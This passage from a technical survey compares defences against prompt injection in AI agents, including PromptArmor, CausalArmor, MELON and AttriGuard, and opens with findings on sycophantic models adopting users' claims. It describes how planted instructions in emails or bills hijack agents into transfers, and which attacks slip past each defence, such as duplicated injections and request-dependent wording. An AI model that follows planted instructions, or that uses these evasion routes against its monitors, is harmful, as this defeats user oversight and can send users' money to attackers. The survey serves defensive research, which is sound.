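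Even an unsupported opinion can be weak evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as the standard for how far a remark should move an answer. In the dog example, the remark moved the gap between "yes" and "no" from 1 to −2, a shift of 3. If users who make such remarks are right 70% of the time, the shift should be only ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which leaves a gap of 0.15. The leading question therefore moved the model too far, but the neutral question omits the remark, and the contrast makes the gap 4. Subtracting the leading run by any amount raises the gap above 1, so reaching 0.15 would take a negative *a* of about −0.28, which is a weighted average of the two runs with 72% of the weight on the neutral one.

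Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest that models treat remarks in a prompt partly as evidence. Four frontier models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. Less sycophantic models were also less willing to accept good corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% of the time. When the same suggestions, half of which were correct, came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and the reliable source, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Rewording a question to remove every claim would also make models less likely to use correct claims.

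The formula also assumes that leading wording pulls the model towards the user's view, which is often false for newer models. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Thirty-five models agreed significantly less often when given a statement ending in "right?" than when asked the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", and only 8 agreed more often. For those 35, subtracting the leading run would increase agreement with the user.

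The choice of neutral wording also matters. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the leading version was "I should go with Luna, right?", 81 models agreed significantly less with the leading version and none agreed more. But when the user said they had settled on Luna and then asked the plain question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often.

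## Removing injected text from documents: PromptArmor and CausalArmor

Some defences against injections clean every document before the agent reads it. Others let the agent read the original and clean a document only if it seems to have caused a risky tool call. Most documents contain no attack, so cleaning all of them takes time and risks deleting something the task needs. The second approach avoids much of this delay and risk, but the defence must identify which document caused the call.

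### PromptArmor

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, clean every tool output with an ordinary language model, which they call the guardrail model. It can be the same model that runs the agent. The defence has three steps:

1. The guardrail model decides whether the tool output contains an injected instruction. If it finds none, the agent receives the output unchanged.
2. If it finds one, it copies out the injected text.
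3. A program finds that text in the tool output, deletes it and passes the rest to the agent.

The guardrail model often gets spacing or punctuation slightly wrong when copying, so the program searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them. If the model changes a word while copying, the program may find no match and delete nothing. If the injected text begins with a common word such as "please", the match could start at an earlier "please" and include all the harmless text in between.

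Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against four static attacks on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the attacks achieved it.

| Guardrail model | Clean outputs flagged | Attacked outputs missed | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
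| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 followed the injected instructions in more than half of the attacks when it acted as the agent, but it detected nearly all of the attacks when used as a guardrail. A model can evidently recognise injected instructions that it would follow during a task.

Weaker models did worse. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.2% of the attacks until Shi and colleagues added a definition to its instructions. The definition cut the misses to 15.7% but raised false alarms from 0.1% to 11.2%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 62.6% of clean outputs when it answered directly and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way.

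All four attacks used fixed, well-known wordings, which a recent model may recognise by their style. An automated search for attacks adapted to the defence had a success rate of only 0.3%.

### Long documents and PISanitizer

A planted sentence is harder to find in a long document. Geng and colleagues inserted instructions to give a wrong answer at random places in inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. They found no public code for PromptArmor, so they wrote their own version with GPT-4o as the guardrail. Across six datasets, the attacks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time without a defence and 24% to 75% with PromptArmor. Length may not be the only reason so many attacks still succeeded, since a request for a particular answer looks less suspicious than a request to send money.

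With PISanitizer, no more than 1% of these attacks succeeded. It doesn't ask a model to judge whether text is malicious. Instead, it tells Llama-3.1-8B to follow any instructions in the document, and has it generate a single token. It then reads the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model drew on each token of the document to produce that output. If *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight on token *k* in attention head *h* of layer *l*, and each layer has *H* heads, the token's score is

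*s*ₖ = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*), summed over the heads *h*.

Taking the maximum keeps uninformative layers from diluting the signal. The program smooths the scores along the document, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case the attacker planted several instructions.

This makes attacks difficult, because an instruction that models follow readily also tends to attract attention and get deleted. Geng and colleagues tried six adapted attacks, including suffixes optimised to lower the attention on the planted text, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds per document and removed less than one token on average when there was no attack.

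PISanitizer does worse when documents contain instructions that the agent needs. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, it cut attack success from 48% to 3%, but benign utility also fell, from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 tasks that the cleaning had affected, and in 11 the tool output contained a legitimate instruction, such as a line in a bill saying which account to pay. The method also misses planted falsehoods, such as a claim that a malicious software package is the best one for a job, because they contain no instruction.

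### Comparing sentences instead of asking a language model

A language model that cleans a document may follow instructions planted in it. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that a paraphrasing model carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. The paraphrase defence still scored well in their tests because the text that reached the target model no longer contained the instruction. A paraphraser with access to tools would be much more dangerous.

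Their own method, SONAR, uses a natural language inference model. This kind of model takes two sentences and gives the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An attacker may be able to fool such a model but can't make it carry out a task. For the user's instruction *I* and each sentence *S*ᵢ in the document, SONAR computes two numbers:

*a*ᵢ = P(*I* implies *S*ᵢ) − P(*I* contradicts *S*ᵢ)

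*c*ᵢ = P(*S*ᵢ contradicts *I*)

A planted command should have a low *a*ᵢ and a high *c*ᵢ. What counts as low or high varies between documents, so SONAR converts both numbers to z-scores, which measure the distance from the document's average in standard deviations. The suspicion score is

*q*ᵢ = z(*c*ᵢ) + z(−*a*ᵢ).

SONAR marks a sentence if its score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or if the inference model classifies it as a command. It deletes the marked sentences, along with neighbours that fit the user's instruction badly or are closely linked to a marked sentence. Deleting the neighbours helps because an injection often spans several sentences. One kind of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time when Datta and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences, and 1.4% of the time when they used the full method.

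On AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions with short accompanying texts, at most 1.9% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. On BIPIA, a benchmark with more varied tasks, the average success rate was 4.75%, but attacks on coding tasks succeeded 15.0% of the time. Cleaning an unattacked AlpacaFarm text took 0.04 seconds, about a third of the time PromptArmor needed with an 8-billion-parameter guardrail. Datta and colleagues also optimised attacks to lower *c*ᵢ, and at most 1.9% of these succeeded. The optimisation left *a*ᵢ and the check for commands intact, so an attack on all three might succeed more often.

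If no sentence stands out, SONAR marks the most suspicious one, so it always marks at least one. It keeps a marked sentence only when it would otherwise delete the whole text. In texts of two or three sentences, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so unless a sentence reads like a command, SONAR deletes the most suspicious one whether or not there is an attack. The unattacked AlpacaFarm texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, and performance on them fell by an average of 4.3 points across five models. The loss could be worse for an assistant that pays invoices if the deleted sentence contained the account number.

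### Rewriting everything as neutral facts

A defence can also reword planted instructions instead of deleting them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that carry out long software tasks by typing commands. The agent's own model rewrote each piece of text the agent read into neutral information, with instructions to drop any commands but keep code, file paths and data unchanged.

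The test used 20 attacks on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. Averaged over five models, the rewriter cut attack success from 58.2% to 41.9%. A much simpler defence cut it to 14.3% by telling the agent to follow only the user's request and repeating this after everything the agent read. But with the rewriter, attack success rose by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. These rises are weak evidence of harm, because the rewriter's tests covered fewer tasks than the tests without a defence.

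The rewriter may perform poorly partly because its instructions require it to preserve code, and in software work a planted command can look like code. A rewriter can also turn an order into a statement that the project requires a certain step, which the agent may then take.

### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, clean nothing until the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one that could do serious harm, such as sending a message or running code. The defence then estimates how much the user's request and each tool output contributed to the proposal. It does this by leave-one-out attribution, which deletes one part of the input at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. For input *C*, proposed action *Y* and a part *X* of the input, the effect of *X* is

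Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

In the invoice example, the user asks for a summary and the agent proposes a transfer. Suppose the transfer has a probability of 0.6 given the full input, 0.5 without the user's request and 0.0006 without the email. The request's effect is ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18, and the email's is ln(0.6/0.0006) ≈ 6.9, so the email is almost entirely responsible for the transfer.

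The full procedure is as follows:

1. If the action isn't privileged, or the agent has read no untrusted text, the program executes it.
2. Otherwise, the program computes the effects of the user's request and of each tool output, and divides them by the number of tokens in *Y*.
3. It flags every tool output whose effect is greater than the request's effect minus a margin τ. If it flags none, it executes the action.
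4. A language model cleans the flagged outputs. It receives the user's request and the name of the tool, and has to remove instructions while keeping relevant facts.
5. The program replaces the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged output with a placeholder.
6. The agent proposes a new action, and the program executes it.

By default τ is 0, so the defence flags an output only if its effect exceeds that of the request. A larger τ makes the defence stricter by also flagging outputs with somewhat smaller effects than the request. The defence doesn't check the new action in step 6, so after it flags an output, safety depends on the cleaning.

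The division in step 2 is called length normalisation. An action's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer actions tend to produce larger effects. If the transfer in the example takes 30 tokens, the effects become 0.006 and 0.23 per token. Normalisation lets the same τ work for short and long actions. It makes no difference at the default setting, because dividing both effects by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

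Commercial services often don't report the probabilities needed for this calculation, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a proxy for the agent's model. With *n* tool outputs, the proxy scores the action *n* + 2 times in one batch: once on the full input, once without the request, and once without each output. When Gemini 3 Pro was the agent, proxies with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, and small ones missed more. An attacker who knew the proxy could optimise text against it, so Kim and colleagues advise keeping its identity secret or changing it regularly.

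Hiding the earlier reasoning matters because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claims. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a landlord's notice contained a false payment requirement. The sanitizer removed the requirement from the notice, but the agent had already repeated it in its reasoning and sent the money anyway. On average, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time when the defence hid the reasoning and 1.75% when it didn't.

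### A conditional guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point during a task:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* × *M* × *e*^(−(β + γ))

*T* is the number of steps in the task, and *M* is the number of malicious actions available at each step. β is the smallest margin by which the agent's log-probability for the user's action exceeds that for any malicious action when the cleaned passages are left out. γ is the smallest amount that including the cleaned passages adds to this margin.

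Together, these mean that the user's action has a log-probability at least β + γ higher than that of any malicious action. Since the user's action can't have a probability above 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most *e*^(−(β + γ)). Summing this over *M* actions and *T* steps gives the bound.

For a task with 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, β + γ = 8 gives 50 × *e*⁻⁸ ≈ 0.017, so an attack succeeds at most 1.7% of the time. With β + γ = 2, the bound is about 6.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when β + γ exceeds ln 50, or about 3.9.

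The proof assumes the cleaning succeeds. A positive γ means the cleaned text favours the user's action over every malicious one, which may be false if the sanitizer leaves the planted instruction in place. The assumptions also fail if the defence never flags the attack. Kim and colleagues don't measure β or γ, but they offer indirect support by showing that agents usually do what the user wants when nobody attacks, and that cleaning greatly reduces the measured effect of planted passages.

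The size of *M* is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues count malicious tools, but they measure effects for complete actions, so transfers to two different accounts are different actions. Counting every possible account separately would make *M* enormous and the bound useless.

### CausalArmor in tests

Kim and colleagues compared CausalArmor and PromptArmor on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the sanitizer in both. They used the benchmark's standard attack and two new ones, which a language model wrote after it was given cases where the standard attack failed. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three attacks, and the times are relative to the undefended agent.

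| Agent model | Defence | Benign utility | Time without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 43.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 48.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 83.8% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 74.7% | 0.0% |
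| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 83.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 87.7% | 0.1% |

Both defences stopped nearly every attack, and they differed mainly in how much they reduced benign utility and how much time they added. PromptArmor lowered benign utility by 12 to 15 points, a loss Shi and colleagues could not have seen because they measured utility only under attack. CausalArmor lowered benign utility by 6 to 7 points on the two stronger models and not at all on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it added much less time. Nobody had adapted the attacks to either defence, and the two stronger models resisted most of them even without a defence.

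DoomArena is a harder test in which a language model plays the attacker. The attacker reads the conversation between a simulated customer and a shop's agent, and rewrites the product catalogue as the conversation goes on. Over 115 tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%. Benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 38% longer. PIGuard, a trained injection classifier, cut attack success to 5.6% but lowered benign utility to 55.1%.

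The attacker in DoomArena adapts its text to the conversation, which is different from searching for text that keeps CausalArmor's measured effects low. The attacker can also delete information that the customer's task requires, so utility under attack is close to zero with any defence. The low attack success rate means that the agent usually avoided doing harm, but the agent still rarely helped the customer.

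CausalArmor saves time partly by checking only privileged actions. If a planted instruction makes the agent recommend a fraudulent shop in a written summary, CausalArmor runs no check, but PromptArmor might have removed the instruction.

### Duplicate attacks and decisive documents

Leave-one-out attribution can miss an attack when two passages are each enough to cause the action. Suppose two emails contain the same planted request, and the transfer has a probability of 0.6 if the agent reads either or both, but 0.0006 if it reads neither. Deleting either email leaves the probability at 0.6, so each has an effect of 0. This is below the user's request's effect of 0.18, so the defence allows the transfer. Deleting both emails would have shown an effect of 6.9.

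A larger τ would flag both emails but also more harmless outputs. Testing every combination of tool outputs soon becomes impractical, since ten outputs have 1,023 combinations. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could approximate Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over different combinations of the other passages. In this example, each email would get about 3.5, half of the joint effect, which is enough to flag both.

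Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor withstands attacks split across several turns. But splitting an instruction is less of a threat than copying it. If the action needs every piece, deleting any one piece prevents the action, so each piece has a large measured effect.

A document may also have the largest effect for a legitimate reason. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice sent by email, and only the email gives the 18-digit account number. Without the email, the model would have to guess the digits, which, if they are random, lowers the log-probability of the transfer by 18 × ln 10 ≈ 41. Deleting the user's request would lower it by only 6.9, even if that made the transfer a thousand times less likely. CausalArmor would therefore flag a legitimate invoice.

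If the sanitizer keeps the account number, the user loses only a little time. If it removes the payment details as a suspected instruction, the agent can't pay the bill, much as happened with PISanitizer. If an attacker has changed the account number on an otherwise genuine invoice, there is no planted instruction to find, so the sanitizer will probably keep the false number as a relevant fact and the agent will pay the attacker.

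## Replacing the user's request: MELON

*MELON*, short for "masked re-execution and tool comparison", runs the agent a second time with the same tool outputs but masks the user's request by replacing it with a neutral task, as in the invoice example. If both runs propose similar tool calls, the defence stops the agent. Unlike CausalArmor, MELON doesn't have to find the document behind a risky tool call and then clean it, two steps that can each go wrong.

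The attacker has no sanitizer to mislead, but the attacker's text reaches the comparison run intact.

### The independence argument

Normally, an agent's next call depends on the user's request. After reading an email, for example, the agent might file it, forward it or pay a bill. Once an injection has succeeded, the agent is working on the attacker's task, so changing the user's request should make little difference to the call.

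Let *u* be the user's request, *u*′ an unrelated request, *o* the tool outputs so far and *a* the proposed call. The argument is then that

P(*a* | *u*, *o*) ≈ P(*a* | *u*′, *o*) if planted text caused the call,

P(*a* | *u*, *o*) ≫ P(*a* | *u*′, *o*) if the user's request caused it.

The CausalArmor example fits this pattern, since the malicious transfer was almost as likely without the user's request as with it. Unlike CausalArmor, MELON changes only the request, so it can detect that something in the tool outputs caused a call but can't identify which document did.

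### How the comparison works

At each step of a task, the defence does the following:

1. The agent proposes its next action as usual, based on the user's request and the history of calls and outputs.
2. A program merges all the tool outputs so far into one text, presents this as the content of a single file, and puts the neutral task in place of the user's request.
3. The same model responds to this altered input. The program adds any tool calls it proposes to a store but doesn't execute them.
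4. The program compares each call from step 1 with every call in the store.
5. If any pair is similar enough, the program stops the whole task. Otherwise it executes the agent's calls and moves on to the next step.

In the neutral task, the model must first follow any instructions in the file and then summarise it. A model asked only for a summary might mention a planted instruction without acting on it, and the comparison would then miss the attack. The prompt includes two worked examples. In one, the content is a remark about a hobby, and the model summarises it without calling a tool. In the other, the file contains a request for a weather report, and the model calls the tool that creates one. When MELON's developers replaced the summary with sentiment analysis, grammar checking or translation, attack success on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%, so the exact task seems to matter little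 if it needs no tools.

The original history shows a series of calls by the agent, which the model may continue instead of looking for instructions. It could also guess the user's request from the earlier calls. Merging the outputs into one file makes both less likely.

The program stores all earlier calls because the two runs may make the same call at different times. The comparison run has no other work to do, so it may propose the attacker's transfer as soon as it reads the email. The original run may check the user's calendar first and propose the transfer a step later. The program can still match that call to the stored one.

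To compare calls, the program writes each one as a short line of text with the function's name and arguments. For an email it keeps only the recipients, and for a bank transfer only the recipient and amount, so differences in a message's wording don't hide a match. An embedding model then turns each line into a list of numbers, φ, that represents its meaning. The similarity of an original call *c* and a stored call *h* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

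sim(*c*, *h*) = φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|)

The program raises an alarm if this exceeds 0.8. With a low threshold, the program could confuse a transfer to a friend with a transfer to an attacker, but thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave almost the same results in the tests.

MELON stops the agent only when a call in the comparison run matches one in the original run. Stopping it whenever the comparison run proposes any call would be simpler, but many injections fail, and requiring a match lets the agent finish the user's task in those cases.

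The developers removed parts of the design one at a time and measured the effect on 629 attacks against GPT-4o.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 68.04% | 32.91% | 0.95% |
| User's request deleted, with no neutral task | 69.07% | 32.43% | 2.70% |
| No store of earlier calls | 67.01% | 29.41% | 1.75% |
| Comparison of whole responses, not just calls | 78.35% | 39.27% | 17.33% |

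Comparing only the calls clearly matters, because when the program compared whole responses, differences in the accompanying prose between the runs hid many matching calls. The evidence for the other two parts is weaker, since the success rates correspond to 6, 17 and 11 attacks. Removing the store can only reduce the number of alarms, so it should not have made the agent complete 22 fewer user tasks. Most of that drop was probably variation between runs, which could also explain some of the difference in attack success.

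MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen in parallel, so running time may less than double. On attacked tasks, He and colleagues found that running time increased by 44% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 107% with Llama-3.3-70B.

### The invoice example

The table shows what should happen in five versions of the invoice example if the model behaves as the design assumes.

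| User asks the agent to | Content of the email | Original run | Comparison run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the email | A planted request, which the agent follows | Transfer to attacker | Transfer to attacker | Correct alarm |
| Summarise the email | A planted request, which the agent ignores | No call | Transfer to attacker | No alarm |
| Pay the invoice | The amount and account number only | Transfer to supplier | No call | No alarm |
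| Pay the invoice | The same, with a request to pay by transfer | Transfer to supplier | Transfer to supplier | False alarm |
| Pay the invoice | An account number that the attacker has changed | Transfer to attacker | No call | Missed attack |

In the first case, the money is safe, but the user doesn't get a summary because MELON ends the task instead of cleaning the email and continuing. In the last case, the user's request caused the payment and the attacker supplied only a false fact, so the independence argument doesn't apply.

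### Results on AgentDojo

The evaluation, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, covered three models on AgentDojo with four static attacks. The developers also tested MELON-Aug, which adds prompt sandwiching by repeating the user's request after each tool output. The last two columns are averages over the four attacks.

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
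|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 80.41% | 69.08% | 16.06% |
| GPT-4o | Sandwiching | 83.51% | 77.86% | 9.18% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 68.04% | 58.78% | 0.24% |
| GPT-4o | MELON-Aug | 76.29% | 68.72% | 0.32% |
| o3-mini | None | 57.73% | 46.50% | 15.78% |
| o3-mini | Sandwiching | 53.61% | 46.38% | 6.72% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 50.52% | 36.29% | 0.95% |
| o3-mini | MELON-Aug | 55.67% | 37.28% | 0.56% |
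| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 74.88% | 54.65% | 28.50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sandwiching | 72.16% | 62.56% | 18.32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 63.92% | 46.30% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON-Aug | 67.01% | 52.94% | 0.72% |

On GPT-4o, MELON-Aug stopped nearly all the attacks and cost almost no utility under attack. On o3-mini it cost about nine points.

The averages for GPT-4o include three attacks that succeeded less than 6% of the time even without a defence. The fourth, AgentDojo's standard attack, succeeded 51.03% of the time. MELON cut this to 0.95%, but utility under attack fell from 54.05% to 32.91% because every alarm ended the user's task. MELON-Aug kept utility at 52.46%, with an attack success rate of 1.27%. Repeating the request seems to keep the agent on the user's task more often, so MELON has fewer hijacked calls to stop. Sandwiching alone still let 28.93% of these attacks succeed.

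Waiting for a matching call also preserved more utility than stopping at the first sign of an injection. For comparison, the developers tested a detector that used GPT-4o to check each tool output for an injection and ended the task if it found one. Average utility under attack was only 20.83%, because this detector also stopped tasks in which the agent would have ignored the attack.

The developers examined 66 attacks that MELON failed to detect across the three models. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal required only text, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten, the original run used information already in the tool outputs while the comparison run made calls to fetch it again. In the other eight, the agent either invented information instead of calling a tool or called a function that didn't exist, and the runs no longer matched.

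### What "provable" can mean

The title of the ICML version calls MELON a "provable defense", although its abstract mentions no theorem and supports the defence with experiments. The algorithm does guarantee that if planted text makes the agent propose a call, and the comparison run has already proposed a sufficiently similar one, the program will stop the task before executing the call.

The guarantee doesn't cover how often the comparison run will propose that call. This depends on how a language model responds to text the attacker chose, which the algorithm can't determine. MELON's guarantee therefore depends on the attacker's added text, unlike erase-and-check's, so a test can check it only for the attacks included in that test.

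Even if the independence argument held perfectly, some attacks could succeed by chance. Suppose a planted request produces a transfer with the same probability *p* in each run, independently. The attack succeeds if the transfer appears in the original run and not in the comparison run, which has probability

*p*(1 − *p*).

This probability is 9% for *p* = 0.9 and peaks at 25% for *p* = 0.5. With three comparison runs, it would be *p*(1 − *p*)³, which is at most about 10.5%. The developers set the models to choose the most probable token each time, which removes most of this randomness, but a deployed agent may not use that setting.

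### When planted text acts differently in the two runs

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% attack success rate against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B without knowledge of the defence, and 95% with that knowledge. MELON also failed against most attacks in a later adaptive test by He and colleagues.

The independence argument assumes that planted text has the same effect whatever the user's request is. This is reasonable for attacks written without regard to the request, but the design doesn't guarantee it, because the model reads the request and the planted text together. If a text produces the malicious call with probability 0.9 in the original run and 0.05 in the comparison run, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of the time. Keeping the neutral task secret gives limited protection, since most attacks succeeded without knowledge of the defence.

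MELON is also vulnerable because it allows a call when that call is missing from the comparison run. The comparison run might fail to reproduce a malicious call because the model refused, went off task or invented a result, and in each case the original call goes ahead. A defence that cleans the tool outputs and requires the call to appear again would block the call after any of these failures. This may stop a legitimate action, but it doesn't help the attacker.

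### False alarms on bills and to-do lists

MELON stopped 9 of the 97 harmless tasks on GPT-4o, a false positive rate of 9.28%. A trained injection classifier stopped 61.86%, and GPT-4o acting as a detector stopped none. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested MELON with GPT-4o in *AgentSentry* and measured a higher rate, 23.71%.

All nine false alarms came from tasks in which the user told the agent to act on instructions in an outside source. In one task, the user asked it to pay a bill that contained instructions for a bank transfer to a given account. In the comparison run, the agent received the same bill and a task that told it to follow any instructions, so it proposed the same transfer. In another task, the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. When a document contains instructions for an action, the agent will tend to make the same call whatever the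 user requested, even if the user requested that action.

MELON's developers argue that these alarms reveal real risks, because the agent would be following instructions that nobody had checked. This is persuasive for the to-do list, since anyone who can edit the page can make the agent do almost anything. It is less persuasive for the bill, because the user asked for that particular payment and suppliers normally say how they want to be paid.

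Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, explain the difference by what the writer of a document has the authority to decide. A biller may set the amount and recipient of a payment the user requested, so a bill that influences those details is not an attack. An unrelated email that changes the same payment is an attack, because its sender has no authority over it. A bill that asks the agent to send the user's password is also an attack, because it exceeds the biller's authority.

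MELON can't make this distinction, because it tests only whether a call depends on the user's request. Changing the similarity threshold wouldn't help, since the two transfers are identical. Asking the user to confirm a flagged payment would avoid abandoning the task, but the user would have to judge whether the account number was genuine.

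## Weakening the language of tool outputs: AttriGuard

MELON raises a false alarm on a bill with payment instructions because the payment appears in both runs, whoever asked for it. He and colleagues presented AttriGuard at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. It keeps the user's request, which MELON alters, and rewrites the tool outputs so that they still inform the model but have less power to direct it. AttriGuard allows a call only if the agent proposes it again after reading the weakened text.

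AttriGuard separates tool calls that the user's request justifies from those that depend on outside text more than the request warrants. It doesn't judge whether the text looks malicious. He and colleagues argue that a plausibility test would be easy to fool, because an attacker can invent a convincing reason why a transfer is a necessary step in the user's task. The defence covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent write a misleading summary.

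### Control effect

Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the agent proposes call *c* after reading the original tool outputs. Let *p*₀(*c*) be the probability after it reads ideal versions that keep all the evidence but can't steer it. The control effect of the outside text on the call is

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the invoice email, and the email contains a planted request for a transfer. If the transfer has a probability of 0.80 with the original email and 0.02 with the weakened one, the control effect is ln(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.75, and the control effect would be about 0.06.

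CausalArmor uses a measure of the same form but deletes the whole email, so it flags a legitimate payment when only the email contains the account number. AttriGuard weakens the email's language instead, which should leave the number in place and keep the control effect small for a payment the user requested.

A program can't tailor the weakened text to the call under test, because it would already have to know what caused the call. He and colleagues avoid this circle with a second quantity, control potency, which measures how strongly outside text steers the agent's next step as a whole. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

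CP = Σ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*) / *P*₀(*a*)], summed over every possible next step *a*.

If the agent can only make the transfer or make no call, the planted request has a control potency of 0.80 ln(0.80/0.02) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.98) ≈ 2.6, and the honest invoice has a control potency of about 0.007. Because control potency isn't specific to any one call, a developer can choose general rewriting rules that should lower it. The same rewritten history can then be used for every call the agent proposes.

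AttriGuard computes neither quantity, because the ideal text doesn't exist and commercial services often don't report probabilities. Instead, it runs the agent once on rewritten tool outputs and checks whether the call appears. With random sampling, this single run would let through the malicious transfer in the example 2% of the time and block the legitimate payment 25% of the time. He and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token, which removes most of this randomness. The run then shows roughly whether the call is still the model's top choice, but not how far its probability fell, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 usually wouldn't change the result.

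### Three rewriting steps

A language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, rewrites each new tool output in three steps. Each step targets a different way text can steer an agent. The examples in the table come from He and colleagues.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten structured data | {"amount": 100, "to": "X"} | The amount is 100 and the recipient is X. |
| Turn direct address into third-person report | You should send the report | The text states that the report should be sent. |
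| Weaken claims of necessity | Payment to A is required to complete this task | The text claims that payment to A is relevant to the task. |

Agents write their own tool calls in structured formats, so similar structures in a document may make a call more likely. Commands addressed to "you" encourage the agent to obey, and claims of necessity make an action look like part of the user's task. Level 1 of the defence uses only flattening, level 2 (the default) adds the third-person report, and level 3 uses all three steps.

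The instructions to the rewriting model go further than these examples suggest. The third-person step also deletes any passage presented as someone's message to the AI assistant. This matters because AgentDojo's standard attack is written as a message from the user. The necessity step deletes a requirement instead of softening it. In one of its examples, the original requires the reader to send Morgan a link before enabling an account, and the rewrite mentions only enabling the account. The same instruction would probably remove the payment to A from the sentence in the table. Deleting more makes an attack less likely to survive, but it also makes the comparison run more likely to lack something a legitimate call needs.

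The method depends on evidence and commands being worded differently. He and colleagues expect it to work less well where everything is code, since the same formal structure may express both. Nguyen and colleagues' neutral rewriter, which had to preserve code, stopped only a minority of the attacks on software agents.

### Replay with a fixed history

At each step of a task, AttriGuard does the following:

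1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls based on the original history.
2. The rewriting model weakens the newest tool outputs, and the program adds them to a stored copy of the earlier ones.
3. The program combines the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the weakened outputs into a new input.
4. The same model proposes its next action from this input.
5. The program tests whether each original call survives, meaning that the comparison run supports it. It executes the calls that survive. For the others, it returns an empty result with a warning about a possible injection and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

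Step 3 holds the past actions fixed, a technique called teacher forcing. If the comparison run started from scratch, it might check the calendar before the inbox, or look up a supplier that the original run had skipped. Such harmless differences would add up until the runs no longer matched. When both runs share the same past actions, a difference in the next call mostly reflects the change in wording.

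The shared past may also carry some of the attacker's influence. AttriGuard reuses the agent's recorded actions word for word, including the text the agent wrote along with its calls. If the agent repeated a false payment requirement in its own words at an earlier step, the rewriting model won't weaken that repetition. CausalArmor hides the agent's earlier reasoning to prevent this.

The survival test has three stages:

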